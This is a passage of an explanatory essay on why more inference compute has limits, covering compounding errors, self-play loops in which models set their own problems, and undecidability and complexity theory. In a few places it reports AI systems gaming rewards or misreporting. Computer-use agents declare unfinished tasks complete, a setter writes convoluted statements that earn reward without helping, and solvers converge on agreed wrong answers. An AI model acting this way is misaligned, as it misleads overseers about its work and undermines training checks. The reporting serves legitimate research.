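A reward model can therefore be imperfect and still save a great deal of computation, but it has to be more accurate for longer reasoning. Only experiments can show whether real reward models are accurate enough on long tasks. The theorem also takes the scores of finished answers as given, so if the final verifier accepts wrong answers, better guidance only helps the system find those answers sooner.

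### Errors that build up and errors that repeat

On a long task, small mistakes can add up even if every step is easy. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is 0.999^n. A common test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

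| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move | Chance of no mistake at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero | 3.8% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, accuracy seems to collapse at a certain number of disks, although the model is equally reliable on every move. Cutting its error rate per move tenfold lets it solve puzzles with only about three more disks.

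*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. As the number of moves increased, accuracy collapsed along the curve expected from small random errors. The study concluded that the models' reasoning had not failed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nine kinds of puzzle, puts more weight on a threshold, attributing the sharp collapse to solutions that are too long for the model to keep track of the puzzle's state.

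If errors are random, a system can remove them with little extra compute by taking a vote at each step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) did this with two puzzles. Each call gave the model only the winning strategy and the current position, and the model returned one move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made an error on at most 8% of calls at any step. At an 8% error rate, a majority of 11 independent calls is wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

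The other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, has far fewer moves but was harder for the models. The player swaps two groups of n counters along a row, which takes 195 moves when n is 13. The models were almost never wrong on most moves, but o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few hard steps once n reached 12, and so did the newer GPT-5.2 when n was 15. Repeated calls kept returning the same wrong move on these steps, so adding more votes didn't help.

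Majority voting can lower accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right move on 40% of calls and the same wrong move on the other 60%. A majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 calls and only about 2% of the time with 101. Coverage, the chance that at least one call is right, is practically 100% over those 101 calls.

Pushkin and Abbé's solution was to have the model work out the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, since a wrong move often leads to a contradiction later. With this method, o4-mini could solve Checkers Jumping up to n = 13, whereas it failed beyond n = 11 when working strictly one move at a time. The look-ahead starts only when votes disagree, so it can't catch a unanimous mistake. However, different models had trouble with mostly different steps, which suggests a second model could help where more calls to the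 first would not.

### Wrong turns and missing abilities

Extra steps are also of little use to an agent that doesn't notice it has made a mistake. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and clicking or typing. When they raised the limit from 15 steps to 100, most models completed hardly any more of the 361 tasks. Fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent declaring an unfinished task complete.

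Using compute for memory worked better, up to a point. Showing the agents one earlier screenshot raised their average success rate from about 18% to over 25%. Four screenshots raised it to 28.6%, but with eight it fell to 27.2%. The agents ran on small models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, which can run on local hardware. Lee and Choi note that other studies found gains from inference scaling in large commercial agents.

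Sometimes the model has no chance of success. It may lack a fact that it cannot derive, or the answer may depend on a measurement that nobody has made. If the model has no chance on a tenth of the problems in a set, coverage can't exceed 90%. The final score alone may not show whether the model never produced a correct answer or produced one that was not selected. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the performance of a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters, given up to 256 samples per question, levelled off below that of a model of the same size trained for reasoning. At least up to that number of samples, extra sampling could not replace the training.

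### Error floors in models that read images

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tried to estimate how much error remains when compute grows without limit. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their experiment used 26 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks of high-resolution images. They also resized the images, which changed the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image). They then fitted the results to the formula

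error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the part of the model that processes language, R is the number of visual tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The error floor, e, is the predicted share of questions the model would still get wrong however large N and R became.

The average floor was 15.5% for reasoning tasks and 7.3% for perception tasks, such as reading text in an image. Zhao and colleagues called a fit saturated if its floor was 20% or higher, and 33% of the reasoning fits and 20% of the perception fits met that threshold. With 40 fits in total, those percentages correspond to five out of 15 and five out of 25, so the difference is based on small numbers. Most fits of both kinds had a floor of 1% or less, but a few tasks raised the averages. The highest floor was 78%, for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images.

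Zhao and colleagues also followed individual questions within each series of models. In 31% of these cases, average accuracy across all model and image sizes was below 20%. Between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, the probability that models gave the correct option rose by more than five percentage points in 32% of these low-accuracy cases and fell by more than five in 28%.

These floors are weak evidence about reasoning models that work longer on a question. The study increased inference compute through larger models and sharper images, but it did not vary the length of the reasoning or the number of attempts. Each model answered each question once, with no random sampling. The floors are also extrapolations from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and a model trained differently could have lower ones. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key would produce a floor too. More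 generally, an average score can keep improving even when scale barely helps on some of the questions.

### Two papers from 2025 and what came after

Much of the argument about limits to reasoning models goes back to two papers from 2025. One of them, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. It compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length, using equal numbers of tokens. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

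Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to generate fewer tokens as the puzzles grew, although most were well below their 64,000-token limit. In failed attempts, Claude often fixed on an early wrong answer and wasted its remaining tokens. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help much.

Critics replied that the test had caused some of the failures. Even at ten tokens a move, writing out the solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, about five times the limit. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, so failing those instances was not evidence of bad reasoning. According to Pushkin and Abbé, Opus and Lawsen (2025) also reported that the same models could write a short program that produced the complete solution.

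These objections explain only part of the result. Claude's accuracy was already close to zero with eight disks, even though the 255-move solution fits easily within the limit. The models also cut back their reasoning while they still had tokens left. Their ability to write the program suggests that they could work out the method but could not carry it out by hand without errors. Later experiments with single steps examined this weakness.

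*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning made the answers worse. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when irrelevant computer code replaced the probabilities. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the probability version, and its accuracy on the code version rose with a larger reasoning budget.

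Longer reasoning also hurt performance in predicting students' grades, where models came to rely on misleading details. A few worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many clues, all the models tended to get worse with longer reasoning.

Gema and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but a model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not drop in this way but Opus 4's did. The Opus 4 result is therefore better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem and found no such drop on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

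Evidence about newer models is mixed and partly indirect. Some steps in Checkers Jumping were still hard for GPT-5.2, but Pushkin and Abbé ran it at low effort and without tools. In the AI Security Institute's tests of models released up to March 2026, raising the token budget did not lower the average score on any of the five benchmarks. But those were ordinary benchmarks without the distractions that Gema and colleagues added.

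Length alone clearly doesn't prevent AI from completing a task. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At the error rates in the Tower of Hanoi table, a job of that length would have almost no chance of success if no mistakes were corrected. Compilers and tests catch many mistakes during software development, but the puzzle experiments deliberately excluded such tools.

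### How much headroom is left

Genewein and colleagues write that giving today's models more inference compute "relatively rapidly leads to a plateau in performance". They think current methods would not be enough to take a system from the level of a typical person to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. They give no data for the plateau and do not say how soon it comes.

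In the AI Security Institute's results, extra inference compute stopped helping on some tasks but not others. Scores were flat on HealthBench but still rising on the hacking exercises at the largest budgets. On FrontierMath, mainly the two oldest models levelled off, so a plateau in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict one in the next.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a plateau. On FrontierMath, 9 million extra tokens raised the score by about 12 points. If returns stay logarithmic, the next 12 points would take another 90 million tokens, and the curve would soon look flat on a linear axis.

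The larger conclusion about superintelligence does not depend on an early plateau, since even steady logarithmic returns would mean that reaching it takes an extremely large amount of compute. Genewein and colleagues compare the problem to chess, where strong programs search only a tiny part of the possible games and rely on good judgement about which moves to examine. AI models get much of that judgement from training, so better models can benefit from more inference compute. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether large groups of AI systems could go further than a single system with the same limits.

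## AI systems that set their own problems

Reasoning models improve by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. People have usually supplied those problems, but a model that has mastered them needs harder ones, so researchers have begun to train language models on problems the models write themselves. If this worked without limit, developers could turn compute into useful questions as well as answers. This training also lets researchers measure, on a small scale, whether models produce harder questions faster than they produce answers.

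### The setter and solver loop

These systems have a setter and a solver, which can be separate models or one model with two sets of instructions. In each round, the setter writes a batch of problems, the solver attempts each one several times, and a verifier checks the attempts. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the setter and solver, rewarding the solver for correct answers and the setter for problems of a suitable difficulty. The next round starts with the updated versions, so the solver keeps what it has learned, whereas extra attempts at inference leave a model unchanged.

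*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of AI systems setting their own problems to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer. Later designs had to deal with the problem that a setter rewarded only when the solver fails will soon learn to produce impossible tasks.

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play in 2017. An agent called Alice does something in a simulated world, and a second agent, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward grows with how much longer Bob takes than she did, so she learns to set tasks that are quick for her but slow for him. Because she has just done the task herself, it is rarely impossible. POET, from 2019, makes random changes to obstacle courses for simulated walkers and keeps the new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. In PAIRED,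 from 2020, a setter designs mazes for two learners and is rewarded by the gap between their scores, so it gets nothing for an impossible maze, which both learners fail.

### The setter's reward

Absolute Zero applies the loop to language models, with Python as the verifier. The setter writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The system discards programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different results when run twice. It starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

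If the solver's success rate on a problem is p, the setter's reward is 1 − p, except that it is zero when p is 0.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used mathematics problems in ordinary language, with no program to supply the answers. Their solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The success rate p is therefore the share of attempts that agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. The setter's reward is

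1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The table compares the two rewards before any penalties.

| Solver's success rate (p) | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, p can't fall below 0.1, because even if all ten answers differ, one of them counts as the majority. A p of 0.1 earns a reward of 0.2.

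Both formulas give zero for a problem that is far too hard, because reinforcement learning works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. If every attempt fails, the solver learns as little as it does from a problem it always solves. Extremely hard questions are easy to produce. A setter could multiply two huge primes and ask for the factors, but the solver would get no useful practice. Huang and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a lower bound on how much the solver still has to learn is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. That product is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.19 when p is one quarter, and only 0.01 when p is one in a hundred.

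Absolute Zero's formula seems to favour nearly impossible problems, since a success rate of 1% would earn 0.99. But the system has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, and on such a problem they will usually all fail. If p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts, then

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The last term subtracts the cases in which no attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the average reward is about 0.07 when p = 1%, 0.65 at 25% and 0.50 at 50%, and it peaks when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it peaks when p is about 6%. More compute per question therefore lets the setter aim at harder problems, but the solver must still be able to solve them sometimes.

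### Gains and how long they lasted

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems from people. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, which rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the practice problems were in Python. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tasks similar to the practice problems, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

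Training the setter helped surprisingly little. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score of another 7-billion-parameter model was 1.4 points lower than when they trained both. They normally showed the setter earlier problems and asked for different ones, and the score fell by 3 points when they stopped doing this. In this system, variety seems to have mattered more than learning to choose the right difficulty.

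Huang and colleagues followed R-Zero for four rounds with models of three sizes. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the share of the largest model's majority answers that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct majority answers (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
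| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The largest model gained about 6.5 points over three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The smallest model peaked after one round. All three still finished well above where they started, so the training was useful, but it did not produce open-ended growth.

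### Harder questions, less reliable answers

The last column declines because the setter was learning to write harder questions, and the solver's majority answer was less often right on them. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and the share of correct majority answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The first-round version of the solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's.

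This is a small measured case of questions being produced faster than reliable answers. The setter could write 8,000 candidate questions in every round. The system answered each one ten times, so labelling the questions took far more attempts than writing them, yet the labels still became less accurate. According to GPT-4o, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by almost four to one in the first round and by less than two to one in the third. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o was always right, and it probably also made more mistakes as the questions got harder.

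Wrong labels only partly explain the later decline in scores. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on their own output. Results were worse when one model both set and solved the problems. Its score peaked after the first round, and by round three only a third of its labels were correct. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

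The fall in reliability comes from R-Zero's verifier, not from the difficulty of the questions itself. Absolute Zero gets each answer by running the program, so a program that is hard for the solver to follow is no more likely to have a wrong label.

### Why the loops stall

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of keeping such a loop stable. The solver had to predict what a Python program would print, and its accuracy started at about 14%. The first method rewarded the solver for matching the program's real output instead of agreeing with its own other attempts. The second admitted a program as a problem only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice.

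| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreement among its attempts | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

The filter made far more difference than the reward. Without it, the setter filled the training pool with programs that had no definite answer, for example because Python may print a set's elements in a different order on each run. Even a reward based on real outputs was then useless. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer almost every time.

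Rewarding a solver when its attempts agree, rather than when they are correct, was also a danger. Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a simple artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. In both languages, giving the setter access to the correct outputs sped up the collapse of solvers rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues explain that such a setter writes clear, well-formed problems, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily.

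Warning signs can appear in training before test scores collapse. When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy in tests on the same kind of task collapsed only when the filter let through 40%. A developer who looked only at test scores could therefore miss the problem for some time.

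Even with a strict filter, improvement plateaued, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the setter's limited ability to invent new problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, similarly argue that a setter with fixed knowledge drifts towards familiar questions, while errors and biases in the loop reinforce themselves. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the setter can reword an old type of question or return to it in a later batch. For example, a problem about two trains and one about two taps filling a bath may look different but require the same reasoning.

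The most direct remedy is to bring in outside material. Yu and colleagues used a collection of 232,000 questions that other researchers had gathered from the web. They showed the setter up to five at a time and mixed some into the solver's training. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no outside questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
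| With 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training on the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, training on about 11,600 outside questions worked as well as training on all 232,000. The smaller model did clearly better with the full collection. The outside questions delayed the plateau, but the comparison does not show how long a loop could keep going with a small, fixed supply of them.

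Other work changes how the system chooses problems. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies agents that use tools to answer questions about images, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A question can confuse the solver without giving it a reason to use a tool or teaching it to use one better. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and solver. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), some systems train several groups of models that evaluate one another instead of grading themselves. The survey also describes a related tendency for long conversations between language models to drift into the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic.

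### Theorem provers that write conjectures

Theorem provers that work in a formal language such as Lean use a proof checker instead of a majority vote, so hard theorems are no more likely than easy ones to get wrong labels.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on machine-generated problems in 2024 while working on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. When it could not solve a question directly, a language model generated many variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trained on those it could prove or disprove, then tried the original again. It solved three of the six questions, although some took up to three days. The variants were all meant to help answer a question that people had chosen, and there was a clear test of whether they had helped.

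Other provers write conjectures as part of their regular training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Poesia and colleagues (2024) built an agent that starts with only a set of axioms, and Dong and Ma (2025) had a model produce new statements from theorems it had already proved.

Bailey and colleagues studied why such systems stop improving when they run for longer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. For each unsolved problem, the setter wrote a simpler related one, and the solver made eight attempts at each. The setter got no reward if every attempt at its problem failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, its reward depended on the solver's failure rate.

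With only this reward, the setter learned to write long, convoluted statements. In a later stage of training, more than 80% of them had conclusions that were alternatives joined by "or". Such problems could have a valid proof and the right difficulty, which is easy to measure, without helping to solve the original problem.

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each new problem on how relevant it is to the unsolved one and how clearly it is stated. They multiplied the setter's reward by this score. The solver then kept improving for 200 rounds. In fewer than 80 rounds, it solved more of the set than the estimated maximum for ordinary reinforcement learning without a setter.

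By the end, the small model had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the small one had trained on those problems throughout. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, and the estimated ceiling with the Guide was 7% higher. Both ceilings come from fitting an S-shaped curve to the results against the logarithm of compute, so the fitted curve levels off even with the Guide.

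People still set much of the loop's direction. They chose the target problems and refined the Guide's instructions by reading problems from a trial run and noting their flaws. Later judgements were automatic but applied the standards people had developed from that inspection.

### New kinds of question

In all these systems, people decided in advance what form a question could take, whether a Python program, a mathematics problem or a statement in Lean. Researchers disagree about whether AI could find new kinds of question.

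In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that an AI system must be open-ended to become superhuman. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Output is novel if the observer's current knowledge gets worse at predicting what comes later, and learnable if studying more of the earlier output improves the predictions. Random noise is not learnable, because studying it does not make it easier to predict, and a textbook stops being novel once the reader has mastered it. In their view, a fixed collection of human data is like the textbook, so a system must keep generating new experience to discover things nobody knows.

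R-Zero meets this standard only briefly, because it stops improving after a few rounds. The loop with the Guide lasts much longer but works towards a fixed list of theorems. Neither result refutes Hughes and colleagues' claim that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI, because they do not claim that existing methods achieve it.

A more pessimistic hypothesis, attributed to Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, is that an "abstraction barrier" prevents systems trained on human concepts from forming new ones, though they can recombine those they have. This would limit questions as well as answers. Rescher's ancient Romans, for example, could have composed any number of questions from their own concepts, but none about software. Similarly, a system setting its own problems could keep writing new questions forever without reaching the most important ones.

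Setters often repeat themselves, which fits this hypothesis, but there are more ordinary explanations. The models in these experiments were small, and they were rewarded for difficulty, variety of wording or usefulness for a known problem, not for new concepts. People also learn concepts from earlier generations and still come up with new ones, so training on human concepts can't by itself explain the barrier. The hypothesis needs some further difference between people and AI systems, such as people's direct contact with the physical world.

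Evidence from games is only partly relevant. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, so it did not depend on human ideas about strategy. But the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning, and no such rules exist for deciding which new concept is worth having.

One possible test is to train a model only on texts from before some concept existed and see whether it arrives at the concept unaided. Recent mathematical results offer another. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the advantages of quantum computers. People posed both questions, so solving them does not show that AI can find new kinds of question. But if one of the proofs introduced a new definition that mathematicians then found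 useful elsewhere, that would be evidence against the barrier.

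## Why harder questions never run out

An AI system that never formed a new concept would still never run out of hard questions. Proofs in logic and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, show that such questions exist for every computer, however large. These proofs also apply to language models, because a model is a program like any other once the software has fixed the random numbers it uses to pick tokens.

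### Questions that no program always answers

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Many mathematical questions can be restated as whether a particular program stops. For example, a short program can check the even numbers in turn, starting from 4, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly if that program runs forever.

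Suppose somebody had a checker that always predicted correctly whether a program stops. They could then write a program called Contrary that gives its own text to the checker, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. Either prediction is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call the halting problem undecidable for this reason. "Undecidable" describes the whole family of questions, since a good enough checker might still give the right answer for any particular program.

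A checker could avoid mistakes by giving no answer in difficult cases. It would never give an answer about its own Contrary, which would wait forever for the prediction. Anyone who trusts the checker can therefore conclude that this Contrary never stops, and can add that answer to the checker. But the improved checker has a new Contrary. In this case, at least, an answer always leaves another question, although the new question is no more interesting than the last.

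### The time hierarchy theorem

The halting problem is an extreme case, because no amount of time is enough to solve it. The time hierarchy theorem deals with questions that a computer can answer given enough time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965.

Let n be the length of a question, and let f(n) and g(n) be two limits on the number of steps a program may take. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps. (The theorem also requires that a program can compute each limit without exceeding it, which holds for all the usual limits.) For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². For a question 1,000 symbols long, n³ is a billion steps and n² is a million.

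The proof uses the same trick as Turing's, which mathematicians call diagonalization:

1. Each question consists of the text of some program M, followed by any number of blank symbols.
2. A program D runs M on that whole question and gives up when its limit of g(n) steps is near.
3. If M has answered "yes" by then, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".
4. Suppose that a program F solved the same problem as D within f(n) steps. Give D the text of F with enough blanks after it. D now has time to see F's answer and give the opposite one, so F does not solve the same problem after all.

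The factor log f(n) accounts for the extra work of running one program inside another. The blanks make the question long enough for g(n) to exceed f(n) by the required margin.

The theorem also applies to any larger limit, so some problems need more than n³ steps, others more than n⁴, and so on without end. Faster computers and better algorithms let us answer more questions, but no amount of compute can answer them all.

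### Short questions with expensive answers

Asking a question can also take far less work than answering it. For example, the question "Does this program, which is at most n characters long, stop within 2^n steps?" fits on a line, and anyone can answer it by running the program for up to 2^n steps. The table shows how long that would take at 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

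| n | Steps (2^n) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1 second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years |

Increasing n by twenty characters multiplies the compute needed for an answer by about a million. If physical compute grew fourfold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, the largest feasible n would rise by only two characters a year.

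No cleverer method can avoid this for every program. Suppose a method always answered in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. A new Contrary could run this method to check whether Contrary itself stops within 2^n steps, and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. Running the method takes far fewer than 2^n steps when n is large, so Contrary would stop within 2^n steps exactly when the method predicted that it would not.

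Many individual programs are still easy. A program that prints one word and ends needs no simulation. The proof shows that every fast method fails on some programs, not that it fails on most of them.

### The busy beaver numbers

The mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a series of individual questions in 1962. He used Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules, with one row for each state. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape.

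| States (n) | S(n) | Year of proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1962 |
| 2 | 6 | 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 | unsolved |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that runs for 47 million steps and then stops. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved only in 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

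In the last row, 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. If N is the value of a tower of 10↑↑8 tens, S(6) is larger than a tower of N tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the first recorded lower bound, from 1964, was 436 steps, and a contributor known as mxdys found the current record machine in June 2025.

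Proof, rather than the size of the number, is the main difficulty in establishing S(6). Somebody has to show that every six-state machine that runs longer than the record holder never stops. One of these machines, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8, then repeatedly multiplies by 1.5 and rounds down. It stops only if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even results seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody can prove it. BusyBeaverWiki compares such problems to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about a similarly simple rule.

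AI has since made some progress on six-state machines. The Russian news article *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the Gemini model. The system found rules for the behaviour of 11 machines with no previously documented analysis, and proved the rules in Lean. The rules summarise many steps at once, but do not show whether any of the machines stops. The researchers provisionally class the machines with Antihydra. In this case, the system's answers replaced a vague question about each machine with a precise one that is still open.

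No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops, one could run it for S(n) steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. Researchers have built a 745-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, no proof from them can establish the value of S(745), so a search for such proofs must fail at n = 745 or earlier, however much compute it uses.

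### Questions whose answers are easy to check

The answers to many of these questions are also hard to check, since confirming that a program stops after 2^n steps may require running every step. Many practical problems are easier to check. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

Complexity theorists distinguish solving from checking with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For a Sudoku of any size, the question is whether a solution exists, and the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly can check a "yes" answer without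 a certificate. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

A "no" answer may have no short proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. By June, researchers had proved that no route was shorter than 855,528 units. Proving that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer.

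The general version of this route problem, which asks whether a round trip exists within a given distance, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for all its cases would give one for every problem in NP. Even if P equals NP, the time hierarchy theorem shows that hard questions would still exist, but none of them would have "yes" answers that are easy to check. "Easy" here means only "in polynomial time", which includes methods that take n¹⁰⁰ steps and are useless in practice. Ya Libnan also cautions that a proof of P = NP might not provide a usable shortcut.

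Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in this from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long some NP problems must take to solve. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP.

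That conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of n rows and n columns. It resembles the determinant, except that every term is added. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, while the determinant needs only polynomially many. As far as Aaronson could tell, both proofs end with a diagonalization, so this technique can show that a calculation mathematicians already cared about is hard. The proven lower bound is still far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes, and the result does not settle whether P equals NP.

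### Professor Grouse and the pupil Gauss

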